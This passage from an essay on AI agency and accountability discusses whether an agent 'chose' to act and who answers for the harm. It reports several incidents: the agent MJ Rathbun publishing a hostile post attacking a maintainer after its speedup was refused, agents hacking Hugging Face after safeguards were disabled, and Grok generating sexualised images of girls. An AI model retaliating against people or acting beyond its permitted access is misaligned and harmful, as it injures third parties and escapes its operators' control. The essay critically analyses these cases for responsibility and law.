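A person's choice also has a mechanism. Neurons fire according to chemistry, and a complete description of the firing would not show that the person never chose. Similarly, a full account of how the model computed each token couldn't, by itself, show that the agent didn't choose. Pattern completion and deliberate choice can describe the same event at different levels.

The two explanations conflict in their strong forms. If the model wrote an attack only because attacks usually follow a rejection in text, any goal it represented had no effect on what it wrote, and changing the goal would make no difference unless that also changed what text usually comes next. The harder case is a model that passes every test because it is predicting what an author with goals would write. To do that in situations no author has faced, it has to keep track of the goal, the options and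 their drawbacks, and let them determine what it writes, which is most of what goal-directed behaviour requires.

The reply is that the mechanism behind a behaviour also matters. Ned Block made the point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that stores a sensible response to every possible conversation of a given length. It would pass any test that fits within that length without comparing or wanting anything. Language models can't be lookup tables of this kind, as the counts of novel strings showed, but Block's point still applies to them. Weighing alternatives happens inside a system, so some of the evidence for it has to come from inside the system.

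Other differences count against some senses of choice and not others. A person's wants last from one setting to the next, while an agent's may last only as long as a line stays in its files, which weakens the case for commitments of Bratman's kind. A person who loses a quarrel has something at stake, but nothing in the public record suggests that MJ Rathbun lost anything when its speedup was refused. That makes it hard to say whose interests the attack served, though an agent with no interests could still act toward a goal, as a chess program does.

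A person who writes an insult within seconds of a rejection may not have weighed anything either. We still hold that person responsible, because people can take in criticism, see what they did and act differently next time. So the strongest difference between the agent and a rude programmer may be what happened after the post.

### Who answers for the post

Some critics think this analysis distracts from the people involved. Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the Python web framework Flask, argues in *Clanker* that whoever uses the machine is responsible for what it does. On this view, if Ronacher's coding tool opens a pull request, Ronacher opened it, and phrases such as "The agent decided" make it easier to move responsibility "into some undefined void". Catalini similarly complained, according to Axios, that human-like language hides the training that caused the Hugging Face attack.

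Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) advises legislators to use "decide" only for the acts of people or institutions, and to specify in law which company set a system's purpose and thresholds. Fortune (2026) notes that saying that AI systems decide suits the companies behind them, because those companies seem less responsible if the public thinks that agents act autonomously.

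Something like this has happened at least once. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes the coverage after Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated sexualised images of young girls. Major news outlets reported that Grok had apologised and that xAI was fixing its safeguards. Grok had written the apology because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology", yet the reports used it in place of an answer from the people who could change the chatbot. The company's own response to Reuters was "legacy media lies".

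MJ Rathbun's apology had a similar effect, at least for the several days when it was the only one Shambaugh had. The operator's eventual apology was conditional ("If this 'experiment' personally harmed you"). The Decoder reports that the operator also told the agent that "we had good intentions". The operator's use of "we" treats the program as a partner, although the operator had installed it, named it and left it running.

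Goedecke answers that OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on how human-like the agents are. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, we could blame OpenAI without first proving that the interns were mindless. Salvaggio's own case against the company is that it switched off the safeguards, set impossible tasks and failed to monitor the result. Those charges would be just as serious if the agents had minds.

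This seems right about responsibility, but Ronacher's rule shows why responsibility and explanation need separating. "I opened that pull request" is a good rule for deciding who has to clean up, though it can be false as an explanation. If the operator's statement is true, the operator neither wrote the take-down nor knew what it said. But the operator left the agent to answer people unsupervised and kept it running for six days after the attack. Those choices were the operator's, and they are blameworthy whatever the agent was doing.

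But Goedecke's argument is about who should be held responsible, while the critics worry about whom people will actually blame. Readers can accept in principle that a company is responsible for its interns and still excuse the company when they read a headline about an AI that "went rogue". An experiment could easily test whether wording has this effect. Half of a group of readers would read an account of the take-down in which the agent "retaliated", and the other half would read one in which the operator's software "published a hostile post". Both halves would then say how much the operator owes Shambaugh.

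The law already deals with harm caused by things that act on their own. In The Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School proposes the law on dogs as a model for AI agents. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if they were careful, while a dog's owner is liable if they knew it was dangerous, or in some places regardless. A court can apply these rules without deciding whether the dog chose to bite. Most people would say that a dog has aims of some kind, but that doesn't excuse its owner.

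Other legal tests are harder to apply. Better Markets points out that negligence depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and that some wrongs require a guilty mind, which may be missing if no human formed the intention. Foreseeability is hard to establish in Shambaugh's case because no attack of this type had happened before, but the next operator would have a much weaker argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Legislators can also rule out some defences. According to *What happens when a new employee brings their agent to work?*, Utah's AI Policy Act doesn't let a company defend itself by saying that the AI tool made the offending statement.

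Stanford HAI raises the possibility that society may sometimes want to hold agents themselves responsible, once they have adapted to their surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. It is hard to see what that would involve for MJ Rathbun. The agent had no known assets to compensate Shambaugh, and after its operator deleted the machine it ran on, nothing was left to answer a complaint.
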